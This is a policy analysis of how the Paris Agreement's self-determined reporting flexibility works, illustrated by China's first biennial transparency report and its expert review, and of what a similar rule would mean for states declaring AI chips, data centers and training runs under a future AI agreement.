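# Reporting relief for developing countries under the Paris Agreement, and what it would mean for verifying AI

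## Reporting on emissions and reporting on AI: the background

The Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, requires its member countries to report their greenhouse gas emissions. It lets developing countries report less fully, later and under lighter review if they say they lack the capacity to do more. The treaty calls this flexibility. Each developing country decides for itself whether it needs flexibility, and China, the world's largest emitter, has decided that it does.

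An agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could borrow the same rule. Suppose a state whose companies train some of the world's strongest models signed such an agreement. The state promises to declare its AI chips, its large data centers and the models its developers are training, then tells the other signatories that it lacks the capacity to report in full. Its declaration leaves out some data centers, its figures are a year old, and the inspectors have to work from documents sent abroad. Could the other signatories still tell whether it was keeping its promises? The answer depends on how reporting works for both emissions and AI, and governments have three decades of practice only with emissions reporting.

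### What an emissions inventory is

Climate reporting is based on the emissions inventory, a national account of greenhouse gases by source, gas and year. It covers what power stations, vehicles, factories, farms and landfills put into the air, and what forests and soils take out of it. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement, and its secretariat in Bonn goes by the same name. The full Paris standard is demanding, and the UNFCCC's *Compilation of examples of the application of flexibility provisions* (2026) sets it out rule by rule. A country must cover seven gases, from carbon dioxide and methane to nitrogen trifluoride. It must also provide an unbroken yearly series from 1990, ending no more than two years before it submits the report, and estimate the uncertainty in its figures.

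Statisticians calculate nearly all of these figures instead of measuring the gas with instruments on chimneys. They multiply the quantity of an activity, such as the tonnes of coal a country burned, by an emission factor, the amount of gas released per unit of that activity. By the default values of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, burning a million tonnes of ordinary steam coal releases about 2.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Statisticians do the same for cattle, cement, fertilizer, refrigerants and other sources, then convert everything into a common unit.

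An inventory is only as good as the fuel statistics, livestock counts and land surveys behind it, so a country can fall short in good faith. Azerbaijan's report in the UNFCCC compilation cites too few trained people, missing data, a lack of IPCC guidelines in farm officials' own language, and bugs in the IPCC's software for calculating uncertainty. Azerbaijan plans to translate the relevant chapters of the guidelines.

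### Two lists, two tracks

The 1992 convention divided countries into two groups. Its Annex I listed the industrial countries, which were the members of the OECD (a group of rich market economies) at the time and many of the former communist states of Europe, including Russia. Every other member became a "non-Annex I" country, a group that has included China, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Chad ever since. A country does not change groups when its income or emissions reach a certain level.

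Article 12 of the convention required every member to report an inventory, a general description of what it was doing about climate change, and anything else it thought relevant. Annex I countries had to give more detail on their measures to cut emissions, and a richer subset, listed in Annex II, also had to report the money and technology they gave to poorer countries. The split was based on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which holds that all countries share the problem but are not all obliged to make the same effort.

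Over the following two decades, governments built two reporting systems on this base. *Understanding the Enhanced Transparency Framework and Its Modalities* (Yu, Abdel-Aziz and colleagues, 2020) describes them as they stood before the Paris Agreement.

| | Annex I (developed) | Non-Annex I (developing) |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Every year | Inside other reports, not yearly |
| Full national report | Every four years | Every four years, depending on support received |
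| Shorter report | Every two years from 2014 | Every two years from 2014; the least developed countries and small islands at their discretion |
| Expert stage | Technical review of inventories and reports | Technical analysis of the two-yearly report |
| Stage among governments | Assessment of progress toward a 2020 target, with comparison between countries | "Facilitative sharing of views" |

The bottom two rows matter as much as the schedule. Negotiators chose their verbs carefully. Experts *reviewed* a German report but *analyzed* a Chinese one, and other governments assessed Germany's progress but only shared views on China's.

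From the mid-2000s, when the Bali Action Plan opened a new round of climate talks, developed countries pressed for a single reporting system for all countries, with some flexibility only for the least developed countries and small island states. They argued that nobody could track progress on emissions without comparable reports. Developing countries answered that they had limited capacity and that the two-track system let them improve at their own pace. Agreements at Cancún in 2010 and Durban in 2011 brought the two tracks closer, with similar reports and checks, but kept them in separate texts.

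This account has four authors, two of whom work at a Chinese government research center. One of them, Wang Tian, was China's lead negotiator on transparency at the time, and the other, Gao Xiang, had co-facilitated the talks on the detailed Paris rules. They wrote in a personal capacity, for a publisher that campaigns on behalf of developing countries. The dates and reporting duties are a matter of record, and the account gives both sides' arguments, though it only briefly covers the objection that a fixed list became outdated as some countries outside it grew rich.

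The developed countries' proposal would have given no relief to China, which is neither a least developed country nor a small island. The Paris compromise was more generous. Article 13 of the agreement created a single "enhanced transparency framework" with one set of rules for all, and it promised flexibility to "those developing country Parties that need it in the light of their capacities". Wang and Gao, in a passage that Yu and colleagues repeat, call the result "enhanced" rather than "common" or "differentiated", in effect saying that neither side won. In principle, the test was now a country's actual capacity rather than its place on a list. Much would depend on who applied the test, and the detailed rules, which governments adopted in 2018, let each country apply it to itself.

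### The three steps of the Paris framework

Each country first submits a biennial transparency report. It contains the inventory and an account of progress toward the country's own climate target, which the treaty calls a nationally determined contribution.

The report then goes through a technical expert review. A team of experts, most of them government nominees, reads it and sends its first questions at least four weeks before a set review week. The country should answer requests for more information within about two weeks. A country's first report, and at least two reports in any ten years, normally require an in-country review, in which the team travels to meet the people who compiled the numbers. The team then drafts its findings, making a "recommendation" where the country has missed something compulsory and an "encouragement" where it has missed something the rules only urge. The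 country has a month to comment on the draft.

The last step is called "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress". Other governments send the country written questions through an online platform, and the country replies in writing at least a month before a working group session, where the discussion continues. A developing country can claim some form of relief at every step, including on the deadline for answering the other governments.

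Article 13 of the Paris Agreement requires the framework to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive". Reviewers check whether a report is complete, consistent and faithful to the IPCC's methods, but they do not go to power stations to read the meters.

### Compute, chips, data centers and training runs

An AI agreement would count different things. A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers. Developers train it by having a computer process enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting the numbers after each small batch so that the model's predictions improve slightly. A training run is the continuous computation that produces a new model or a major new version of one. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Both use compute, or processing power.

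Compute comes from specialized chips that do a great many simple multiplications at once. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and later chips are faster. A data center is a building, or a campus of them, that houses such chips by the thousand and supplies them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. The size of a training run follows from simple arithmetic. Take 100,000 H100s, run them for 90 days, and assume that they achieve 40 percent of their rated speed:

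100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

This calculation multiplies a quantity by a rate, like a line in an emissions inventory. A state that can count chips and hours can produce the number, and an outsider who knows those counts can check it.

That is the main reason proposals for checking AI start with compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the UN, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. It notes that many properties of these models are hard to verify directly, even for the companies that build them, because the methods for looking inside a model are not yet good enough. Compute is easier to verify, partly because training a frontier model takes a huge amount of it. By the board's figures, that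 amount has doubled about every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips also take up space and draw power. The industry is concentrated too. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, and few companies have the means to train a frontier model.

A national emissions inventory has to cover millions of cars, fields and boilers, whereas an inventory of frontier compute would cover a modest number of very large sites. The operators of those sites already log what their chips are doing, at least for billing. This seems to make it harder to believe a country that trains frontier models if it claims that it lacks the capacity to report, although a ministry may well know less than the companies it regulates.

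Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to reporting on AI than to reporting on emissions. Few governments mind who learns their cement output, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that the location or size of a large AI cluster can reveal strategically sensitive information. States may resist inspection for that reason alone. An incomplete declaration could come from a state that is hiding a data center or from one that cannot keep track of its data centers, and the declaration itself would not show which.

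A developer can rent computing power in another country, so a training run's owner may be in one country and its chips in another. An agreement would also have to settle which country reports the run. Climate reporting has no close equivalent to this problem, because emissions are counted in the country where they occur.

### Reporting, verification and enforcement

Reporting is what a state says about itself. In an AI agreement, a state would make formal declarations, for example that a certain data center holds 40,000 AI chips. Verification means using evidence to check whether the declaration is true and complete. Inspectors might compare the declared number with shipping records or the site's power use, and they would also look for undeclared data centers. Completeness is usually harder to verify than accuracy, because an omission gives inspectors no declared figure to check. Enforcement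 is the response if inspectors find 60,000 chips instead, which could be a demand for an explanation, a loss of privileges under the agreement, or sanctions.

The Paris framework has strong reporting, partial verification and very little enforcement. Its expert reviewers question the numbers countries report but don't gather their own evidence on the ground, and the committee that oversees compliance may not punish anyone. A thin report therefore leaves the other members knowing less, but it doesn't impede inspections or penalties, because the treaty provides for neither.

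Most serious proposals for AI would require more than that. The UN Scientific Advisory Board states that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside verification. It also observes that suppliers can withhold compute, unlike data or algorithms, so checking and enforcement could be linked. In one scheme the board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute supplier would confirm the notification before switching on the chips. Because the rest of such a system depends on the report, a missing one would be more than a gap in the statistics.

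### What governments have agreed on AI so far

Nothing of this kind is in force between the leading AI powers. Their commitments to one another in late 2026 are recent, thin and mostly about talking. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the terms from a White House fact sheet ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two points from the Chinese side, with a round of talks due in November. Hours before the fact sheet came out, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, described the summit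 as ending without a formal AI agreement. The fact sheet does not really contradict them, because, as Berkowitz noted, it was unclear what sort of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel.

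The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, relies on Bessent's account alone. Such a promise limits what each side may do, and Bessent described no way for either to check that the other is keeping it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami.

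In 2024 the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organization, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature. The treaty commits its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not require anyone to declare chips or training runs.

Britain's proposal is the closest to this report's subject. On November 30, 2026, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that the UK would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI with four "guardrails". Two concern control over AI systems and their use for good purposes. A third would have developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly, and a fourth would let independent experts check that developers are managing those risks. The UK's AI Security Institute was to publish details of new international standards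 before the Miami meeting. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on December 2 that Britain wants this agreement before any AI law of its own. It has until the Manchester summit, which the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) sets for November 27 and 28, 2027.

A verification system is built from disclosure and independent checks, but as announced these apply to companies. The four guardrails do not require a government to declare anything about itself, and they leave open whether some governments might do less than others. That question would come up quickly in the G20, where nine of the nineteen member countries, including China, were outside Annex I in 1992 and still are.

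## How the Paris flexibility rules work

Two sentences in Article 13.2 of the Paris Agreement cover which countries may do less. They provide flexibility to developing countries that need it and require the detailed rules to reflect this. The agreement does not define "developing country" or when a country needs flexibility.

Most governments still classify themselves as developed or developing by the lists in the 1992 convention, but the division is less clear than it was. The UNFCCC's *Biennial transparency reports and national inventory reports* (2025), a synthesis of the first reports under the new system, counts Türkiye and Belarus among the developing countries that reported receiving climate finance, although both are in the convention's Annex I.

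Need is the harder condition. Governments addressed it in decision 18/CMA.1, the detailed rules they adopted in Katowice, Poland, on December 15, 2018. The annex, the UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018), has 199 numbered paragraphs. Countries cite these paragraph numbers when they claim flexibility, so readers need the numbers to follow a claim.

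### How a country claims relief

Under paragraph 6, the use of flexibility "is to be self-determined", so a country can take it without anyone's approval. A country that does so must tell the other members which provision the flexibility applies to, concisely describe the capacity constraint, and estimate how long it will need to improve. One constraint can cover several provisions, and the country sets its own time frame for improving.

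Azerbaijan's first biennial transparency report (BTR), excerpted in the UNFCCC compilation, shows how little a country needs to write to claim flexibility. Azerbaijan invoked paragraph 85, on estimating how much each climate policy cuts emissions, citing insufficient data, expertise and modeling tools. It aimed to do better by its third report. It gave a vaguer timeline for improvements on uncertainty, "the next BTR cycles, when analytical tools are available."

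A later decision, 5/CMA.3, gave countries the code "FX", for flexibility, to enter in cells of the reporting tables that they leave unfilled under these rules, with an explanation in a box alongside. They may collapse rows or columns that contain only FX. The code distinguishes gaps claimed as relief from those marked "NE", for "not estimated", which any country may use for small sources.

Paragraph 6 bars reviewers from reviewing a country's decision to use flexibility or its capacity to manage without it. Paragraph 149(e) repeats the ban and extends it to the country's time frames for improvement. If a country with a large statistical office wrote that it had too few staff to estimate uncertainty and would need until 2040 to hire more, the review team could not challenge its decision to use flexibility, its claim about staffing or the date.

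### What the relaxed rules allow

The annex contains sixteen relaxed rules: eight on the inventory, four on policies and projections, three on the expert review, and one on the session among governments. The table groups a few of them. To identify its "key categories", a country ranks its sources and sinks by size and counts down from the largest until together they reach a set share of the total. Countries are supposed to use better methods for these categories than for the rest.

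| Subject (paragraph) | Ordinary rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Key categories (25) | Count up to 95 percent of the total | Count up to a threshold no lower than 85 percent |
| Uncertainty (29) | Numerical estimate and discussion for all categories, and for the trend | Discussion in words for key categories, where data for a numerical estimate are unavailable |
| Insignificant sources (32) | May skip a source below 0.05 percent of national emissions or 500,000 tonnes, whichever is lower; skipped sources together stay below 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent or 1 million tonnes, whichever is lower; together below 0.2 percent |
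| Quality control (34, 35) | Must write a plan, carry out checks and report on them | Encouraged to do so |
| Gases (48) | Seven | Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, plus any of the other four that the country has reported before, has in its climate target, or covers with an activity under Article 6 (international carbon trading) |
| Time series (57) | Every year from 1990 | The reference year or period of the climate target, and every year from at least 2020 |
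| Latest year (58) | At most two years before submission | Three years before submission |
| Effects of policies (85) | Estimates of expected and achieved cuts, to the extent possible | Encouraged |
| Projections (92, 95, 102) | Required, reaching at least 15 years past the next year ending in zero or five | Encouraged; may stop at the end of the target period and use less detailed methods or coverage |
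| In-country review (158, 159) | For the first report, for at least two in ten years, and whenever the previous reviewers recommended it or the country asks | Centralized review instead, though a visit is encouraged |
| Answers to reviewers' requests (162(c)) | Within two weeks | Within three weeks |
| Comments on the draft review (162(f)) | Within one month | Within three months |
| Answers to other governments (192(c)) | One month before the session | Two weeks before the session |

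Tonnages are in carbon dioxide equivalent, and the percentages for insignificant sources leave out land use and forests.

The flexibility rules differ greatly in how much they reduce reporting. The one on time series probably saves the most work. A country that measures its climate target against 2005 and submits its report at the end of 2024 would ordinarily need 33 inventories, one for every year from 1990 to 2022. With relief under paragraphs 57 and 58, it needs only three, for 2005, 2020 and 2021. Other governments could then compare 2005 with 2020 and 2021, but they could not see when emissions rose fastest or whether 2005 was a typical year. Azerbaijan used this relief and reported 1990, 2020, 2021 and 2022.

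The relief for insignificant sources is small, especially for a large emitter. Half a million tonnes is 0.05 percent of a billion, so for countries emitting more than a billion tonnes a year, the limit on each source is a fixed tonnage instead of a percentage. A country that emits 10 billion tonnes can skip a source of up to 1 million tonnes under the relaxed rule, or 0.01 percent of its total. Its skipped sources must total less than 20 million tonnes, compared with 10 million under the ordinary rule, so it could not hide a steel industry among them.

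A country that lowers its key category threshold from 95 to 85 percent still reports the sources that drop off the key category list, but it may use cruder methods for them. The rule on uncertainty is the only relaxed rule with its own factual condition, which is that the data needed for a numerical estimate are unavailable. Reviewers could hardly test that condition without asking about the country's capacity, which they are not allowed to do.

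A developing country that uses the flexibility is encouraged, but not required, to carry out quality control, report the effects of its policies and publish projections. The two further concessions on projections therefore matter only to countries that choose to publish them. One allows projections to cover a shorter period. If the latest inventory year is 2022, projections must normally run to at least 2040, but a country with a 2030 target may use this concession to stop at 2030.

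### What reviewers may still write

A review team can still find fault with a report that uses flexibility. The UNFCCC's handbook for these teams, *Review Guidance for BTR Reviews* (February 2026), distinguishes between relief that lowers a standard and relief that removes the obligation.

If a relaxed rule sets a lower standard, reviewers hold the country to that standard. In the handbook's example, a country invokes paragraph 58, which allows data up to three years old, but submits data four years old. The team should issue a recommendation, because the three-year limit is compulsory. If the data were three years old, the team should make no comment, not even to encourage faster reporting. If the relaxed rule only encourages countries to provide something, as with projections, reviewers may encourage the country to provide it but may not issue a recommendation.

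The team also checks that the country has supplied its three pieces of information and issues a recommendation if any is missing or unclear. Reviewers can therefore object if a country gives no reason, but not because they think its reason is a bad one. Under the handbook, reviewers should not ask a country that has used flexibility to improve "in the next submission", since that would impose a deadline. If the country has dropped an obligation altogether, they may encourage it to report by the date it set for itself.

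Reviewers may discuss at length what capacity a country lacks in order to help it, but not to question its claim to lack that capacity. Under paragraph 162(d), the review team draws up a list of capacity-building needs with any country that needs flexibility, and donors can use the list to direct money and training.

Flexibility also affects what reaches the compliance committee, which looks for "significant and persistent inconsistencies" between reports and rules. In May 2026 the committee was still working out criteria for these, drawing on the recommendations that review teams make. Review teams make no recommendation about a gap that a country has properly claimed as relief, so the committee is unlikely to count it against the country.

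### Reports still come every two years

These rules let developing countries report less and later, but most must still report at least every two years. Common summaries wrongly say that developing countries in general may also report less often. Paragraph 5 is easy to misread this way because it lists frequency as an area of flexibility, alongside scope and level of detail, but none of the sixteen relaxed rules changes the two-year cycle. The decision that accompanied the Paris Agreement in 2015 had already required a report at least every two years from everyone except the least developed countries and small island developing states. Paragraph 11 confirms that those two groups may report at their discretion.

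Their relief comes with membership of a group, so a country in either group can skip a report without naming a constraint or a date. This relief also doesn't depend on a country's capacity. Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world, is on the UN's list of small island developing states and could have skipped its report, but it submitted one.

The first reports were due by December 31, 2024. The UNFCCC synthesis covered 66 developing countries that had reported by mid-April 2025. By June 5, 2026, 91 had reported, including 27 from the two groups with no deadline, according to the UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026). So about 25 reports arrived more than three months after the due date, though some of those may have come from countries with no deadline. The sanction for lateness is mild. If a report is more than a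 year late, under paragraph 198 the secretariat arranges for the country to take part in the session with other governments anyway.

The second round of reports is due in December 2026, according to *Lessons Learned from first Biennial Transparency Reports* by PATPA, a partnership of governments and practitioners that work on climate reporting. That round will be the first chance to compare the dates countries set themselves with what they did.

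### Limits on the relief

Developing countries can claim only the sixteen kinds of relief listed in the rules, whatever other constraints they face. Where a paragraph of the rules has no relaxed version, a developing country has the same duty as a developed one. It must use the IPCC's 2006 methods, cover energy, industry, agriculture, land use and waste, and account for progress toward its climate target.

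Paragraph 3(f) adds a minimum by asking every country to maintain at least the frequency and quality of reporting that the 1992 convention required of it. This is weaker than a ban on reporting less than before, because a country that used to report more than required could cut back to that level without breaching this principle.

Two other paragraphs do depend on a country's own reporting record. Under paragraph 48, a country that has ever reported one of the four industrial gases must keep reporting it. Under paragraph 33, a country that has estimated the emissions from a source must include that source in every later report while the emissions continue. These rules stop a government from dropping a figure when it becomes embarrassing. They might also make a cautious statistical office slow to publish a first estimate, since it could not drop that gas or source later.

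The rules don't limit how long relief lasts. When the time frame a country has set for itself ends, it can set another and again give only a short explanation. The pressure to improve comes from the general duty to identify areas for improvement "to the extent possible".

Rich and poor countries alike can protect confidential information under separate rules, without claiming that they lack capacity. A country can enter "C" for confidential in a table, and paragraph 47 allows for merging some figures to protect business or military information. Under paragraph 164, a country can also mark information it gives reviewers as confidential, and the reviewers then cannot publish it.

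### Declining a visit without giving a reason

Paragraph 159 lets a developing country choose a centralized review whenever a visit would otherwise be due, including when the previous review team recommended one. Even without this flexibility, paragraph 153 requires the country's consent for any visit.

Paragraph 6 seems to require a country that declines a visit to explain its choice, since the three duties there apply to any flexibility in the annex. The UNFCCC secretariat proposed the opposite reading in *Proposed approaches for the BTR review issues* (May 8, 2026). It argued that reviewers check only the information that countries report, and that the choice of a centralized review is not part of that information, so the three duties do not apply. It proposed the same for the extra week to answer reviewers and the extra two months to comment on their draft.

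The lead reviewers accepted the proposal at their meeting on May 19 and 20, in which 87 experts took part. Lead reviewers are experienced experts who run the review teams in pairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. According to the UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026), a country using these three kinds of relief does not have to state a constraint or a time frame. The review report will only note the choice in its introduction.

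The reasoning relies on the limits on what reviewers check. Those limits explain why reviewers could not issue a recommendation to a country that declined a visit without giving a reason, but they do not show that the country had no duty to give one. Paragraph 6 does not distinguish between relief in reporting and relief in review, and paragraph 5 expressly lists the scope of the review as an area of flexibility. Still, no other body was checking for these explanations, so the new guidance will probably decide what happens in practice. The guidance ranks below the 2018 decision, and governments could settle the point when they review that decision, which they have agreed to do by 2028.

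For now, a country can decline to receive the reviewers at all without explaining why. Oddly, if it leaves out nitrogen trifluoride, a gas used in making computer chips, it has to say what prevented it from counting the gas and when it expects to start.

### The bargain at Katowice

The Paris Agreement had left open who would decide whether a country needed relief, and the Katowice conference had to settle it.

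The conference president tabled a complete text on December 14, 2018, the last scheduled day, and governments adopted it the next day with its flexibility clauses almost unchanged. The draft is available in the UNFCCC's *《巴黎协定》第十三条所述关于行动和支助的透明度框架相关模式、程序和指南* (2018), a Chinese edition with the annex in English. It differs from the final decision in small ways, such as having "and" instead of "or" in the threshold for insignificant sources, so anyone borrowing the wording should take it from the decision.

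The decision gave developed countries a single rulebook, a common starting date, a fixed list of concessions with numerical floors, and a requirement that countries explain in writing any reporting concessions they use. Any developing country that claimed need could use every concession on the list. It controlled that claim and was protected from reviewers who might doubt it. Developing countries were also promised money. The decision recalls that they "shall" receive support for reporting, and it urges the Global Environment Facility, a fund that pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, to help finance the reports.

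The principled argument for letting countries decide for themselves is that the framework must be "non-intrusive" and respect "national sovereignty". An outside ruling on whether a ministry has enough competent staff would intrude further than a review of its emissions figures, because it would require examining how the government works. Such a ruling would also be hard to keep free of politics. Most reviewers are government nominees, and paragraph 149(a) forbids reviewers to make political judgments.

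The practical argument against making countries prove that they lack capacity is that the burdens are real, and proving them would take up the time of already scarce staff. In the submissions and first reports that the UNFCCC synthesis of June 2026 draws on, more than twenty countries said they depended on a handful of trained people, so a few departures could leave a ministry with no one who knew how its last inventory was compiled. More than twenty relied heavily on foreign consultants. Money came project by project, often late. Some countries had no law requiring other ministries to share data, and companies withheld figures they considered commercially sensitive. One country observed that applying the flexibility rules itself takes clear guidance and sustained technical support. These are countries' own accounts, and the countries were also asking for funds, but the complaints are specific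 and agree with one another.

The argument against self-determination is that it removes the test that Article 13.2 seems to contain. The treaty gives relief to countries that need it, but if each country judges its own need and no reviewer may disagree, then in practice any country that claims to need relief gets it. A government could claim a shortage of capacity because full reporting was expensive or the figures were awkward, and the claim would look the same as an honest one. The evidence of hardship shows that many countries need relief, which hardly anyone disputes, but it does not answer this objection because it is little help in judging whether a large, well-staffed government needs relief.

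The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. There is a strong case for not making small administrations prove need, but it applies only to small ones. A rule could have exempted countries below some level of emissions or income from any questioning and let reviewers question the rest. The 2018 text instead protects all developing countries equally.

How countries used this freedom in the first round gives some support to each side. According to Sustainability Magazine's *COP30*, 47 of the 66 developing countries in the first synthesis used at least one kind of flexibility, most often on the coverage of their inventories and on projections. The other 19 used none, although nobody could have stopped them, so the option did not lead everyone to take it. The follow-through was weaker. The UNFCCC synthesis found that only 25 of the 66 outlined plans for improving later reports. Even if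 all 25 were among the countries that used flexibility, 22 others took relief without presenting such a plan. (An improvement plan is more than the time frame that paragraph 6 requires, so this does not prove that they broke the rule.)

Only publicity restrains countries' claims to flexibility. Expert review teams may not question a claim, but countries publish their reasons, and other governments, researchers and journalists are free to dispute them. Written questions from other governments are less useful for challenging a claim, because they lead up to a session on climate finance and progress toward the country's target, and paragraph 192(c) lets the country reply that a question is out of scope.

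## What China claimed and how reviewers responded

China submitted its first biennial transparency report on schedule at the end of 2024, according to Xinhua's *China submits documents on tackling climate change to UN* (2025). The environment ministry led the drafting, and the State Council, China's cabinet, approved the text. The foreword to *The People's Republic of China First Biennial Transparency Report on Climate Change* (Government of China, 2024, unofficial English translation) states that the report "fully complies" with the Paris rules. A report can comply despite large gaps if the country claims relief for them.

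### The claims

China listed its claims in a table covering the eight inventory rules that have a relaxed version. It used seven of the relaxed versions, at least in part.

| Subject | What China did | Reason it gave | Plan for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years covered | Reported 2005, 2020 and 2021 | Too few basic statistics to go back to 1990 | Improve data collection, then decide whether to report more |
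| Latest year | Reported 2021, three years before submission | Basic statistics arrive too late | Same as above |
| Gases | Reported six, leaving out nitrogen trifluoride | No basic statistics | Improve monitoring and data collection in the industries concerned, then decide whether to report |
| Quality control (two rules) | Carried out checks but had no written plan | None | Write a plan, name the agency responsible and follow the plan |
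| Uncertainty | Gave no numerical estimate for the trend | No underlying data | Improve data collection and assess the trend "as appropriate" |
| Insignificant sources | Left out some uses of two kinds of industrial gas, and nitrous oxide from coastal fishponds | No statistics or literature | Carry out surveys and case studies, then decide whether to report |
| Key categories | Did not use the relief | | |

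The last column in China's table is headed "Anticipated time frames for improvements". China filled it with plans but gave no dates. For the years covered, the latest year, the missing gas and the insignificant sources, it promised only to decide later whether to report.

China also gave no reason why it could not write a quality control plan. The entry reads "not involved", probably a literal translation of the Chinese for "not applicable". China had carried out checks, such as comparing the fuel use in its road transport model with the national fuel balance, and lacked only the written plan. Reviewers may object to a missing reason or time frame, so they could criticize this entry and the undated plans, but not the relief itself.

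China used all the relief the rules offer on which years to cover, submitting only the three inventories it had to. *Facilitative Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (Chen, 2026), a presentation to other governments on China's behalf, puts the country's net emissions at 7.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2005 and 12.5 billion in 2020. The new inventory has no figures for the 14 years in between.

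China published numerical uncertainty ranges for individual years but did not estimate the uncertainty in the change between years. For example, it reported that its wastewater emissions could be 32.4 percent higher or lower than stated in both 2005 and 2020. The uncertainty in the change has to be estimated separately, because an error that recurs in both years largely cancels out. If an emission factor is 10 percent too high in 2005 and in 2020, both totals are wrong but the percentage growth is right. China's targets are mostly about change since 2005, so the missing estimate is the one that matters most for judging them.

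China's stated reason, a lack of data, is not very convincing here. China calculated its yearly ranges by propagation of error, and the IPCC's standard version of that method also gives a range for the trend, using largely the same inputs.

China sometimes did more than it had to. It used the ordinary 95 percent threshold for key categories and estimated how much some of its policies had cut emissions, though a country claiming relief may leave those estimates out.

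### What China may leave out as insignificant

By its own figures, China gets very little leeway from the relief for insignificant sources. The calculation starts from its total emissions, excluding land use and forests. *Introduction of Chinese First BTR and Expert Review*, a set of slides by Gao, Ma and colleagues at two institutes under the environment ministry, puts the energy sector's 2021 emissions at about 11,007 million tonnes. Chen gives energy's share of the total as 76.9 percent.

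11,007 million tonnes ÷ 0.769 ≈ 14,300 million tonnes

The relaxed limit of 0.1 percent of the national total would be 14.3 million tonnes, so the lower, fixed ceiling of 1 million tonnes per source applies. That is about 0.007 percent of the total. Without relief, the ceiling would be half a million tonnes, or 0.0035 percent.

The limit for all skipped sources together is about 28.6 million tonnes. It would take at least 29 sources, each just under the ceiling for a single source, to reach that limit, and China named only a handful. China's experts estimated that the skipped industrial gases came to less than 1 million tonnes, but China also stated that it had no statistics or literature on them, so a reviewer has little to check.

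The relief on gases applies however much of a gas a country emits. A tonne of nitrogen trifluoride warms the planet about as much as 16,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century, so a country that released more than about 62 tonnes in a year could not leave the gas out as insignificant. Under this relief, China, a large electronics producer, could still leave it out.

### China's earlier inventories

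Before this report China had compiled inventories for eight scattered years: 1994, 2005, 2010, 2012, 2014, 2017, 2018 and 2020. It tended to submit them late. Going by the list in Gao and colleagues' slides, the newest data were ten years old when China submitted them in 2004, seven years old in 2012, and five years old in 2017, 2019 and 2023.

The reports were also often late. China submitted its first biennial report under the old system, due in December 2014, on January 12, 2017, according to the UNFCCC's *Technical analysis of the first biennial update report of China*. It submitted its second on June 25, 2019, according to the UNFCCC's *Technical analysis of the second biennial update report of China* (2020). It submitted the fourth and last together with its first Paris report at the end of 2024.

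The Paris report was a clear improvement on that record. It came on time, its data were three years old instead of five, and it covered two consecutive years. The relaxed rules may have demanded little of China, but they still required more than it had done before.

China also could not simply combine its old inventories into a series, because the Paris rules require newer IPCC methods and updated factors for converting each gas into carbon dioxide equivalent. When China recalculated 2005 on the new basis, energy emissions rose by 223 million tonnes and farm emissions by 104 million, while forests and land absorbed 59 million tonnes less. The net total rose by about 430 million tonnes, or 6 percent. Comparing an old figure for 2014 with a new one for 2020 would therefore be misleading.

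But China recalculated its inventory for a year almost two decades earlier. It had inventories for five years between 2005 and 2020 that it could have updated in the same way, but the relief meant it did not have to.

### The review in Bonn

A team of seven experts reviewed the report in Bonn from September 15 to 19, 2025. China had used its right to decline a visit. The team started sending written questions on August 20 and asked more than 80 in all. Its two lead reviewers came from Russia and Brazil, and the others from Norway, Japan, El Salvador, Cuba and Türkiye.

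These details come from the side under review, in slides by Gao Qingxian and colleagues. (Gao Qingxian is not the Gao Xiang who co-facilitated the talks on the Paris rules.) According to the slides, reviewers asked about methods, emission factors, data sources and the codes China had entered in its tables. They also asked why some required information was missing altogether. Gao and colleagues attribute most of those gaps to provisions that did not apply to China, or to methods and data that were not ready. They advise China to explain such gaps next time instead of simply "skipping" them. China's report therefore seems to have had unexplained gaps besides those for which it claimed relief.

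None of the kinds of question on the slides is about whether China needed the relief, which reviewers may not ask.

The team's conclusions are not public. Gao and colleagues listed the review report as "currently under preparation" in slides for a regional workshop in Brunei. NIES's *The 23rd Workshop on Greenhouse Gas Inventories in Asia* (2026) dates the workshop to August 3 to 6, 2026, more than ten months after the review week. No published version of the report had appeared by early December. Other countries have also waited a long time, though not quite as long. The UNFCCC (2026) took almost nine months to issue its report on Ghana, which it reviewed in December 2025, and about eight months for Brazil.

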